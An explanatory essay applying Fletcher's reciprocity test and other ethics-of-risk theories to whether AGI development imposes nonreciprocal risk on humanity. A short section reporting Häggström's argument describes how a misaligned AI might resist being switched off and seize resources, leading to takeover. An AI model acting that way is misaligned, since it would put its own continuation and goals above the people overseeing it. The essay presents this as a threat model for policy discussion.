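# Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk as a test for AGI development

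## What makes a risk reciprocal or nonreciprocal

Drivers impose reciprocal risks on one another. Each can injure the others about as badly as they can injure him, and each puts up with that danger in order to use the road. A plane flying over a house imposes a nonreciprocal risk, because it could crash on the people inside, and nothing they do at home endangers the pilot. In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of accident liability on this difference. The theory also bears on artificial general intelligence, since one can ask whether building it is more like driving or more like flying over other people's houses.

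Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ mainly in how much of this work the AI must be able to do and which people it is compared with.

Lawyers already disagree about the comparison. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, dominate frontier AI development. With some qualifications, he would hold these companies to the rule that courts apply to ordinary drivers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil instead likens frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay when they hurt someone, however careful they were.

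### Negligence and strict liability

Both rules belong to tort law, the branch of civil law that lets the victim of a wrong sue the person who committed it. Negligence makes a person liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a person liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* explains the difference through the duty each person owes. A motorist has a duty not to injure others by driving badly, so a motorist who drives well and still hits someone has not breached it. A blaster has a duty not to injure others by blasting. He breaches it whenever debris injures a neighbor, even if he set the charge perfectly.

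American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The standard definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars (reproduced in course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School). The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of "common usage". The previous *Restatement* also counted an activity's value to the community in its favor. The third dropped that factor (Simons 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*), so a company can no longer argue directly that its activity is too useful for strict liability. Shavell (2018) looked at tort law in other countries and found none that limited strict liability to uncommon activities.

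A common danger hurts its victims just as much as a rare one, so it is not obvious why rarity should matter. According to Simons, the *Restatement*'s drafters justify the distinction by appealing to reciprocity. When a large part of the community drives, the risks of driving are "imposed by the many on each other", whereas the owner of a tiger endangers neighbors who keep no such animal. Simons calls Fletcher's article the most famous academic defense of this reasoning.

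### Fletcher's two paradigms

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, complained that the first *Restatement* attached strict liability to very hazardous activities without saying why ordinary hazards deserved different treatment. He thought the real conflict in tort law was between two views that judges held of what an accident case is about, which he called the paradigm of reciprocity and the paradigm of reasonableness. In his view, the usual account of a contest between negligence and strict liability missed this conflict.

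The paradigms of reasonableness and reciprocity both separate background risks, which people must bear without compensation as part of living together, from risks that violate someone's rights. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a court weighs the costs and benefits of the risk for the community, and the victim recovers nothing if the benefits are greater. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, a court looks only at the two parties and compares the danger that each created for the other, regardless of the activity's social value.

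The two approaches often give the same result. If two drivers collide and neither has done anything unusual, neither owes the other anything. A judge could explain this by saying that each endangered the other equally or that driving benefits society. The approaches give different results when a useful activity endangers outsiders. Fletcher's examples include airplane overflights, air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms.

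Fletcher dated the rise of reasonableness to the nineteenth century and treated *Brown v. Kendall* (1850) as the pivotal case. Kendall was beating two fighting dogs with a stick to separate them when he raised it and hit Brown, who stood behind him, in the eye. Earlier courts would have presumed that Kendall must pay unless he could show an excuse. Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts made Brown prove that Kendall had failed to take ordinary care. Fletcher argued that later judges used the ordinary care standard to permit any risk whose benefits outweighed the expected harm, including risks that people created knowingly. A streetcar company that knew its cars sometimes jumped the tracks could leave the injured to bear their own losses, because better rails would raise fares. Fletcher wondered why passengers should benefit at the expense of innocent victims.

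His alternative gives victims a right to compensation for harm from nonreciprocal risks, which are "greater in degree and different in order from those created by the victim". A risk is reciprocal when the parties expose each other to roughly the same degree of danger.

Fletcher based the definition on a principle of equal security, which he modeled on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Under this principle, each person has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People who take part in a risky activity give up a little of that security in exchange for the freedom to endanger others to the same extent, so they have no complaint when an ordinary accident happens to them. Strict liability among such people would also achieve little, because each would exchange the risk of suffering a loss for the risk of having to pay for one.

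Fletcher was less committed to this theory than many of his readers supposed. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described the article's main contribution as an intellectual history of the courts' shift from Kantian to utilitarian thinking. He later wrote in *Remembering Gary-and Tort Theory* that he had "implicitly favored" reciprocity but had never believed that anyone could resolve the conflict between the two paradigms. Economists of law attacked the reciprocity test as incoherent almost as soon as it appeared.

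### The cases behind the theory

In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft below and flooded a neighbor's working coal mine. The contractors had been negligent, but because they were independent, the law did not hold Rylands responsible for their negligence. In 1868, the House of Lords ruled that he still had to pay for the damage.

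Fletcher found the judges' reasons inadequate. Judge Blackburn said that anyone who brings onto his land something that will "naturally do mischief" if it escapes must answer for the damage. Water in a pipe or fire in a fireplace would also do mischief if it escaped, but Blackburn would hardly have imposed liability for those. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of land, which Fletcher thought was closer to an adequate reason. The neighbors were miners, and a large body of water above their tunnels was a danger that was not part of their way of life and that they did not create for anyone else.

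He then supposed that Rylands had built the reservoir in textile country, among mills, dams and other reservoirs. Every owner there could flood the others, so the risks would offset one another and Rylands would owe nothing, even if the water and the construction were exactly the same. Whether a risk is reciprocal therefore depends on what the neighbors are doing as well as on the dangerous thing itself.

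*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) involved a ship captain who kept his vessel tied to a dock in Minnesota through a two-day storm. The ship battered the dock, causing $500 in damage. Putting out to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably, but it still made the ship's owner pay. In Fletcher's terms, the ship threatened the dock in a way that the dock did not threaten the ship. If two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy, each would have put the other's hull at risk and neither would have owed anything. Fletcher conceded that *Vincent* was "not entirely apt" for his theory, because shipowners and dock owners ordinarily bargain with each other and can agree in advance on who pays for storm damage. He therefore treated the case as if the shipowner never had to bargain with dock owners.

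Fletcher's clearest contrast comes from aviation. Two planes in the same airspace expose each other to the risk of a collision, so a pilot who hits another plane is liable only for negligence. People on the ground do nothing to endanger the planes above them, and Fletcher cited a draft *Restatement* that made owners and pilots strictly liable for ground damage. The American Law Institute's 1965 draft had covered only abnormal aviation risks, but a year later its members voted to drop that limit. The *Restatement (Third)* leaves the question open. Simons reports that its drafters concede that flying meets neither requirement for an abnormally dangerous activity, because it is common and little risk remains when everyone takes care. Fletcher's test and the American legal category thus give different answers about ground damage from aviation. Showing that the risks of AGI development are one-sided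 would not, by itself, show that an American court must apply strict liability to it.

The keeper of a wild animal is liable for any harm it does, but the owner of an ordinary pet generally is not. In Fletcher's view, this is because most households have pets, children or friends who create some small danger for the neighbors, and these dangers cancel out. Bringing an unruly horse into a city creates more danger than neighbors ordinarily impose on each other. The argument about pets is weaker than it looks, because dogs also bite many people who don't own one. About half of American jurisdictions have statutes that make dog owners strictly liable even if the dog had never shown any sign of being dangerous, and Simons suggests that a sense of one-sided risk may lie behind those laws.

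### The community of risk

The theory also covers negligence, because it compares risks within a particular group, which Fletcher called a community of risk. Pet ownership creates reciprocal risks within the community as a whole, and ordinary driving creates them among people who drive normally. A driver who speeds through a red light imposes more risk on those drivers than they impose on him, so his risk is nonreciprocal. If the person he hits was driving just as badly, the risks are reciprocal again, which is how Fletcher explained the old rule that a negligent victim recovers nothing. He therefore regarded negligence and strict liability as applications of one idea. Courts compare the risk with the mild hazards of everyday life in strict liability cases and with what is normal in a particular activity in negligence cases.

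Driving imposes both reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks. Two motorists impose equal risks on each other, but Fletcher said that motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians and other bystanders. Anyone who compares AGI development to driving has to say whether the rest of the world is more like other motorists or like pedestrians.

### Excuses and justifications

For Fletcher, a victim of a nonreciprocal risk has a right to compensation, but the person who created the risk does not always have to pay it. The victim's right depends on the risk, while the duty to pay depends on whether it is fair to single out this particular person, and an excuse can make that unfair. Fletcher recognized two excuses, unavoidable ignorance and compulsion, which he traced back through a 1616 English decision, *Weaver v. Ward*, to Aristotle.

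*Smith v. Lampe* (1933) shows how ignorance can excuse someone who creates a risk. The barge *State of Ohio* ran aground in fog on the shore of Lake Erie near Lorain, and its owner blamed a man who had been sounding his car horn. In Fletcher's telling, the man saw a tug heading for the shore and honked to warn it off. The tug's captain was expecting a signal to guide him into port, and the honking happened to match it, so he steered toward the sound. The honking was highly dangerous, and anyone who understood the situation would have wanted it to stop. But the man was excused because he had no fair chance of knowing about the signal.

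The leading example of compulsion is the New York case *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). A robber chased by his victim climbed into a taxi and ordered the driver to get away, according to the Casebriefs summary *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*. The driver jumped out of the moving cab, which ran onto the sidewalk and injured a pedestrian. Fletcher argued that nobody could fairly demand that a man stay in a car with a gun pointed at him. He did not claim that jumping was the right thing to do. With a crowd nearby, it endangered more lives than it saved.

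Justifying an act means saying that it was permissible and that others may do the same in similar circumstances, as with self-defense. Excusing an act leaves the rule against it in place and means only that this person cannot fairly be blamed for breaking it, because of pressure or ignorance, as with a killing under duress. If someone justifies a risk by its benefits, the victim's right gives way to the right to run the risk, but if they have only an excuse, the victim's right survives, although there may be nobody to enforce it against. Fletcher's historical objection to the paradigm of reasonableness was that judges had turned ordinary care from an excuse into a justification.

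It is hard to define when a choice counts as compelled. Simons finds it hard to explain why the captain in *Vincent* had to pay for damaging a dock to save his ship, while the driver in *Cordas* did not have to pay for injuring pedestrians when he saved himself. Both men made a deliberate choice in an emergency. A gun is more frightening than a storm seen from a safe mooring, and the damage to the dock was much more certain than the injury to any pedestrian, but neither difference yields a clear rule.

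### Compensation without a ban

In Fletcher's theory, a nonreciprocal risk gives its victims a right to compensation, but not a right to stop the activity. Rylands, for example, owed money for the flooded mine, but reservoirs remained legal. Fletcher wrote that tort law protects individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities". In his view, courts should not forbid such an activity, or punish people for it, merely because its risks are nonreciprocal. Society may often need to distribute risk unequally, he wrote, and damages then replace the equal security that the victim has lost.

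New York's highest court made the same separation in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970). It treated whether a cement company should pay its neighbors for air pollution as a question of the parties' rights, but it considered the economic effects of closing the plant when deciding whether to order the pollution stopped.

Fletcher saw that a duty to pay could sometimes end an activity as surely as a ban would. In such cases, he thought the state should subsidize the activity or set up a public compensation scheme, because leaving the victims unpaid would be unjust. His defense of one-sided activities against bans covers only reasonable ones, meaning those that do the community more good than harm. On Fletcher's terms, therefore, nonreciprocity alone does not justify prohibiting AGI development, but anyone who wants to permit it has to show that it does more good than harm.

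### The test in four questions

Fletcher never set out his theory as a procedure, but it reduces to four questions, which are best asked in order.

1. Which community of risk is the relevant one? Fletcher admitted that this is often unclear. If half the farmers in a district spray their crops from the air, the risk is reciprocal among them, and one might say that it is always nonreciprocal toward the other half. He was also unsure what to say about a motorist who runs down a pedestrian on the way to his own parked car, since the two men endanger each other at different times. For AGI, the candidates range from the few companies building it to everyone alive.

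2. How unequal is the risk within that community? The comparison covers both degree and kind. A dog and a cat next door to each other presumably offset, but Fletcher had no formula for a car and a bicycle, or for a man who plays baseball in the street and a neighbor who hunts quail in the woods. He thought that such judgments depend on seeing likenesses, and he accepted that lawyers would find this imprecise. Simons offers two ways to measure: against the risk that the victim's own activity creates, or against a fixed background level. These can disagree. A recluse who endangers nobody bears a one-sided risk from every pet on the street by the first measure and none by the second.

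3. Does the person who created the risk have an excuse? Here the inquiry turns from the danger to the person, and asks what he could have found out and whether he was free to act otherwise. Fletcher noted that people who blast rock or spray crops seldom have an excuse, because they choose the work and know its hazards. Nor can a person plead an emergency that he created himself. Whether an AI developer could plead either excuse depends largely on what its leaders knew.

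4. What follows? If the risk is reciprocal, the injured person bears the loss. If it is nonreciprocal and the person who created it has no excuse, that person pays. If he does have an excuse, the victim goes without damages from him, though Fletcher suggested that such victims might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme. None of these outcomes stops the activity.

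## When a risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it

Fletcher's test determines who pays after someone gets hurt. A family under a flight path may also want to know whether the pilot had any right to fly over their house. If people have a right not to be killed, it seems to follow that they have a right not to have their lives put in danger.

Taken strictly, that right would forbid almost everything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls it "socially untenable", because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. Letting residents waive the right does not help much. If a driver needs the consent of everyone he endangers, each resident can veto every car, and the driver can veto a neighbor's coal fire because of the smoke. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism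 Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises a similar objection to moral principles that do not add up harms and benefits across people. She thinks they work only in a few odd cases, and that if extended to ordinary risky conduct, "they would rule out all action".

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the idea of preserving the right by ignoring very small probabilities. In the natural rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum size of harm, and Nozick saw no better basis for a minimum probability. Hansson points out that a slight chance of a great harm differs from a slight harm, but he agrees that any cut-off would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

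### The limits of consent

Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give under fair conditions. They imagine people choosing the rules of a society before knowing what position they will hold in it. John Rawls thought these people would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would weigh each position by the share of the population in it, as Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each person would assume a 20 percent chance of becoming one and choose the society with the best average prospects. Rawls's choosers would refuse some gambles that Harsanyi's would accept. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown how people with different attitudes to risk would reach agreement.

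In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that actual consent still matters, provided that it is informed and voluntary. A patient who will die without a dangerous operation has little choice, but her consent still entitles the surgeon to operate because the surgeon did not cause her predicament. A worker may also prefer toxic fumes to unemployment, but Steigleder argues that this preference does not entitle the employer to expose him if she could easily make the work safer, since she would be exploiting his need.

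It is also hard to inform people properly about a new technology. Experts can give them a probability, but it may be wrong, and Hansson argues that for a layperson the chance of such a mistake may be the larger part of the danger. Agreeing to a one-in-a-million risk does not mean agreeing to the risk that the estimate is wrong.

### Nozick on compensation and fear

Nozick pictured each person's rights as a boundary around them. He asked why a society should ever forbid people to cross that boundary, rather than let them cross and make them fully compensate the victim. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed. Allowing crossings with compensation resembles Fletcher's treatment of useful activities that impose one-sided risks, which may continue as long as someone pays for the damage.

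When two people bargain over permission, both can gain. One of Nozick's objections is that if one of them may instead act first and then pay just enough to leave the other no worse off, he keeps the whole gain.

Nozick's other main objection to permitting harm in exchange for compensation is that it would cause fear. Suppose a man slips, breaks his arm and collects $2,000, which fully compensates him. An acquaintance might think him lucky. But if a stranger told the acquaintance, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", the acquaintance would spend the month afraid. A society that permitted assault as long as the attacker paid compensation would frighten everybody, including people who were never attacked. No particular attacker would have caused those people's fear, so no attacker would clearly owe them anything for it. Nozick therefore thought that a society may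 prohibit some acts even if it could compensate their direct victims.

People who are forbidden to impose a risk may also be owed compensation. Nozick's main case was a small group who insist on punishing wrongs themselves instead of joining the agency that protects everyone else. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought that private enforcement creates so much danger and fear of open conflict that the agency must forbid it, but that the agency must then compensate the people it has stopped.

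However, fear is a weak basis for a general theory of risk. Steigleder notes that some fears are unreasonable, and that people often don't know that someone is endangering them. Keeping a danger secret would prevent fear but hardly make the danger more acceptable.

### Hansson's criterion

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. He calls this the exemption problem and answers it by proposing a series of rules and correcting each one.

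Ordinary risk analysis permits a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it. Hansson's example is a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more than it loses, but the neighbors bear all the health risk and receive only a small share of the money. The rule lets a benefit to one person justify a danger to another, which Hansson finds implausible.

He next considers permitting a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who bears it. This rule protects the factory's neighbors, but it also bans nearly all traffic, because a resident of Stockholm and a particular stranger gain nothing from each other's driving.

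Hansson solves the traffic problem with reciprocity. He widens the rule to permit a risk that several people share as part of a system, if each of them gains more from the system than they lose from the risk. The resident accepts the risk from other people's driving and in return may drive. Fletcher used the same exchange to explain why drivers owe each other nothing for ordinary accidents, whereas Hansson uses it to explain why they may drive at all. The widened rule covers only exchanges of like for like, in Hansson's words "apples for apples, but not apples for pears".

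Many exchanges of risk in industrial life are less direct. Suppose a woman lives beside a factory whose product she never uses, and relies on the product of a distant factory. A man who lives beside the distant factory uses only what is made near her. Neither benefits from the factory next door, but both may benefit from living in a society that has the two factories. Hansson therefore widens the rule again, to permit any risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under this version, a pedestrian who never drives could have no complaint about traffic if she gains enough from other things society does.

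This version is too permissive. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. This system still works to everyone's advantage, so he adds that each person must receive a fair share of the advantages. His final criterion permits a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the exposed person benefits.

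A defender of a risky project can point to its total benefits under ordinary risk analysis, but under Hansson's rule he must explain why it is acceptable to expose Ms. Smith in particular. This explanation is harder to check when the system is wider, because a factory owner could cite almost any comfort of modern life as part of Ms. Smith's reward. Steigleder has a related doubt about appeals to reciprocity, as he thinks it is difficult to tell whether all the different risks people impose on one another balance out.

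### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a more practical method. The analyst first lists everyone concerned and records whether each person is exposed to the risk, benefits from it or helps to decide on it. One person can have several of these roles. The analyst then splits these groups into smaller ones, looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and examines how the risks and benefits fall on individuals.

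Hansson's earlier criterion explains why some combinations are troubling. A mountaineer who climbs alone for pleasure decides on the risk, enjoys the benefit and bears the danger. The neighbors of the Swedish factory bear the danger but receive little of the benefit and may have had no say in the decision. If the factory's owner lives elsewhere, he decides and profits without being in danger. Hansson remarked in 2004 that it matters morally whether a person risks his own life or somebody else's to make himself a fortune. An analyst who only adds up deaths and profits would miss this difference, since the totals could be the same in both cases.

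### Steigleder's two kinds of risk

Steigleder thinks a theory of rights must protect the people who act as well as the people they endanger. He gives priority to those in danger, because they depend on someone else's decision. Nobody may expose them to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason.

Steigleder uses the example of a pistol to show that a risk can wrong someone even when no harm follows. Smith finds a pistol on a table, has no idea whether it is loaded, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still wronged him, because any reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. Steigleder therefore judges risks by what people could reasonably know beforehand.

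A ban on all risk would also violate the rights of people who want to get on with their lives. Steigleder therefore separates "F-risks", which people may generally take because a ban would restrict their freedom too much, from "W-risks", which threaten others' well-being and need a special justification. Many F-risks involve harm that is unlikely and either minor or easy to repair. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather.

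Some F-risks could kill someone, but only if the person taking the risk fails to control it. Steigleder puts careful driving in this group. He rejects the view that reciprocity makes driving permissible, because pedestrians and cyclists do not endanger motorists in the same way. He thinks driving is permissible because an attentive driver can be sufficiently sure of not hitting a pedestrian who follows the rules. When the driver stops paying attention, the danger becomes a W-risk. Steigleder admits that the example is controversial, and many pedestrians do die every year.

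He accepts three reasons for imposing a W-risk. The people affected may have given informed and voluntary consent. In an emergency, one person's more important right may take priority over another's less important one. Finally, a risky practice may be the only way to avoid greater risks or to protect people's rights better. Criminal courts, for example, sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone's rights would be less secure without the courts.

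A practice justified in this last way has to leave every affected person better protected than they would be without it. It may distribute danger unequally, but the people who face the most danger must have a way for themselves, or at least their descendants, to leave that position. Steigleder also wants the community to compensate anyone who gets hurt, with larger contributions from those who benefit most. Fletcher would usually make the person who created the risk pay.

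### A vaccine that will kill some of the children

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right only if one can justify it to each person individually. They do not let many small benefits outweigh one person's great loss, so they would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than cure any number of headaches. It is less clear how they should treat a policy that carries a small risk for everyone. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes judging each person's complaint ex ante, by their prospects before anyone acts. Other philosophers judge complaints ex post, by what happens to people afterwards.

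Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyzes one leg in each. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. The chances are independent, so about 1,000 children will die with the second vaccine.

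Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The safe vaccine gives each child 8, and the risky one gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose the risky vaccine for her, and the same reasoning holds for every other child. Afterwards, the doctors could tell each bereaved family that they had chosen what was best for that child given what they knew.

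An ex post contractualist reaches the opposite conclusion. At least one child will almost certainly die from the risky vaccine, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralyzed leg. Frick thinks this misses an important difference between the risky vaccine and a hypothetical third one that saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail in 1,000 whose names the doctors know. The expected death toll is the same, but the doctors could not tell those 1,000 children that the third vaccine was in their interest.

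Frick's argument permits large risks as well as small ones. With these values, the risky vaccine is better for every child as long as its chance of failure is below 20 percent. At 20 percent, about 200,000 children would die.

Rüger objects that Frick's theory depends too much on whether the victims can be identified. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either kill the one hostage whose box is ordinary glass or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass boxes will keep them alive but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then slightly higher if the villain fires the single deadly shot (about 9.62 against 9.52), so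 Frick's theory favors letting that hostage die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should matter morally.

This worry matters in practice because people who impose a risk might avoid finding out whom it will hurt. Frick partly answers it by excusing people's ignorance only when learning more would require more than one could fairly expect of them. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that ex ante contractualism may not supply a complete ethics of risk but does identify considerations that any such ethics needs.

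### A risk that could kill everyone together

The vaccine example assumes that the children's chances are independent. Suppose instead that the risky vaccine has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in all million children at once. Each child's prospects are still worth 9.99, so Frick's reasoning still favors that vaccine. A contractualist like Frick considers only individual complaints, so he cannot count the loss of the whole group as a further harm beyond the individual deaths. For a risk of human extinction, he would ask whether taking the risk gives each living person better prospects than the alternatives. If it helped some people and harmed others, he would compare their strongest individual complaints. People not yet born raise a further problem for this view.

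Hansson's criterion also sets no upper limit on the size of a disaster, but he rejects the usual argument for relying on expected totals. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, a government can be fairly sure of saving about 100 lives, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson says explicitly that this does not apply to a nuclear war. Anyone defending a risk of extinction under his rule would have to show that each exposed person gains from the system and gets a fair share. People could not receive those benefits later, because the disaster would end the system that was supposed to provide them.

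Nozick holds that a policy of permitting harm if the victims are compensated cannot cover injuries that nobody can compensate, so requiring compensation for human extinction amounts to forbidding it. It is less clear what he would say about a small chance of extinction, because he rejected a probability threshold without finding a simple replacement.

Steigleder takes the strictest position. He counts any risk of mass death as a W-risk, even if it appears controllable, so the developer of a technology that could kill everyone could not rely on Steigleder's defense of careful driving. The developer would need consent from everyone affected, and the emergency exception does not cover permanent practices. The remaining justification would be that the technology is the only way to avoid greater risks and protects everyone's rights better. Even then, if the technology did kill everyone, no community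 would survive to insure the victims. Steigleder adds that people may have to accept precautions against catastrophe that prove stricter than necessary, unless the precautions themselves carry a risk of catastrophe.

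## The case that AGI development is a one-sided risk

A handful of companies are trying to build AGI, and some critics believe it could kill everyone. If the critics are right, decisions made by companies in California endanger a farmer in Bolivia, although he does nothing to endanger those companies. Nobody asked him whether he accepted the risk. In Fletcher's terms, he is like the family under the flight path, except that he can't escape the danger by moving.

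### The taxi and the opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The annoyed driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

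Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Both men weigh a benefit against a far greater harm, but Häggström sees three differences. The passengers know the odds of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The stakes are also much higher with AI, since GPT-5 might help many millions of people and a disaster might kill eight billion. The driver also asked his passengers for permission, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

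The lack of permission is the strongest support for this conclusion. The unknown odds could be lower than 1 percent as well as higher, so ignorance favors restraint only if developers have to prove that the risk is small. Häggström places the burden of proof on them, as does the philosopher David Klotz (2026) in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. Klotz relies on the precautionary principle, which in its strong form holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious or irreversible harm. He adds that the principle shifts the burden of proof but is not a ban.

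The higher stakes are harder to assess because the possible benefits grow along with the possible harm. For a passenger who expects to live another 40 years, a 1 percent chance of death reduces expected life by almost five months, which is a terrible trade for five minutes. If a billion people took the same gamble, each would face the same expected loss, so the number of people alone does not make the gamble worse for any of them. It could be better for them if AI cured a disease that would otherwise kill them. But a catastrophe could also destroy the rest of the biosphere, and adding up the individual gambles leaves out that loss.

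OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and humanity survived. Häggström holds that a good outcome does not show that the decision was right. His example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable". The people who ran the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Steigleder would judge them as he judged Smith, who pulled the trigger of a pistol that happened to be empty.

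### Why the danger might be real

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He would not object if the driver proposed a maneuver with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of killing everyone in the car, because crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. His argument therefore depends on AI posing a much larger risk, and he gives three reasons to expect that it does.

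He argues that a machine could become vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Evolution is unlikely to have brought humans close to the limits of intelligence, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. He also believes developers could build such a machine fairly soon, though he considers the timing much more debatable. Unless developers make sure the machine's goals fit human welfare, it may pursue other goals at our expense. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so even a harmless-sounding goal could bring it into conflict with people.

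Someone who rejects these premises can deny the extinction risk without taking a position on reciprocity. The one-sided view is an argument about what developers owe others if the danger is real.

### Consent from a whole population

Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent, which would bar Altman from risking anyone's life without that person's agreement, does not suit large projects. The closest comparison he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Giving everyone affected a veto would produce the stalemate that Hansson described. Without a veto, people could not opt out, and Hansson would deny that they had given informed consent.

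Häggström asks instead for collective democratic consent. He points out that even a successful AGI project would probably disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society, so the public has a claim to decide whether it goes ahead. Real consent would require voters who were well informed about AI risk and elections in which it was a central issue, and he saw neither in August 2025.

Elected governments already allow the companies to work. A defender could cite this as public consent, but the evidence is weak if few voters had the question in mind. Häggström mentions polls suggesting that a "silent majority" in Western countries would slow the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

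An election would also exclude the farmer in Bolivia, who has no vote in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Häggström wants American regulation followed shortly by binding international agreements, which would at least involve the farmer's government. An election would also let the majority impose the risk on the minority that votes against it, so the risk stays one-sided even when it is decided democratically. Hansson would still ask what the outvoted people receive in return.

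### Applying Fletcher's test

The companies developing AGI impose roughly reciprocal risks on each other. If OpenAI's work could kill Anthropic's employees, Anthropic's work could also kill OpenAI's. They are like pilots sharing the same airspace, and everyone else is like the people on the ground. Because a catastrophe would affect everyone else too, those who see the risk as one-sided treat the whole population as the community of risk.

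Most of that population creates no comparable danger for the developers. People and AI researchers expose each other to car accidents and infections, so those dangers cancel out and the risk from AGI remains. A few governments could kill the developers with nuclear weapons, but a teacher or a farmer could not. If Häggström is right about the size of the AGI risk, it is nonreciprocal by both of Simons's measures, because it far exceeds the danger that the victims pose to the developers and the background level of risk that people must accept from one another.

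The danger covers the whole planet, so people lack the way out that Steigleder required. People outside the companies also have almost no say in how much risk the developers take. Both facts make the imbalance worse, although Fletcher's definition does not depend on them.

On Fletcher's theory, the one-sided risk of AGI development would give its victims a right to compensation, but it would not justify stopping the work. Häggström goes much further, calling the companies' present course "morally impermissible", and thinks the rest of us should tell them to stop. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), calls for a legal ban on superintelligence. Neither conclusion follows from one-sidedness alone. Both require another premise, such as Nozick's view of injuries that nobody can compensate.

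### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Hansson's three roles show where the imbalance lies. The table applies them to a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

| Group | Decides | Benefits if AGI succeeds | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of frontier companies | Yes | Yes, in money and power | Yes |
| Investors | Partly, through funding | Yes | Yes |
| Governments that host the companies | Partly, through regulation | Probably | Yes |
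| Users of AI products | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| People who do not use AI | No | Uncertain | Yes |

Everyone is exposed to the risks of AGI development, but groups differ in how much say they have in it and how much they can expect to gain, and the groups with the most say also stand to gain the most.

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) uses these roles to describe how people come to depend on one another. In an externality, one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk. In a paternalistic relationship, one party decides while another benefits and bears the risk, as when a surgeon and patient rely on a tool that someone else's AI designed. AGI development is an externality for people who gain nothing from AI, and closer to a paternalistic relationship for people who gain from it but have no influence over it. Neither description fits perfectly, because the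 developers are also at risk.

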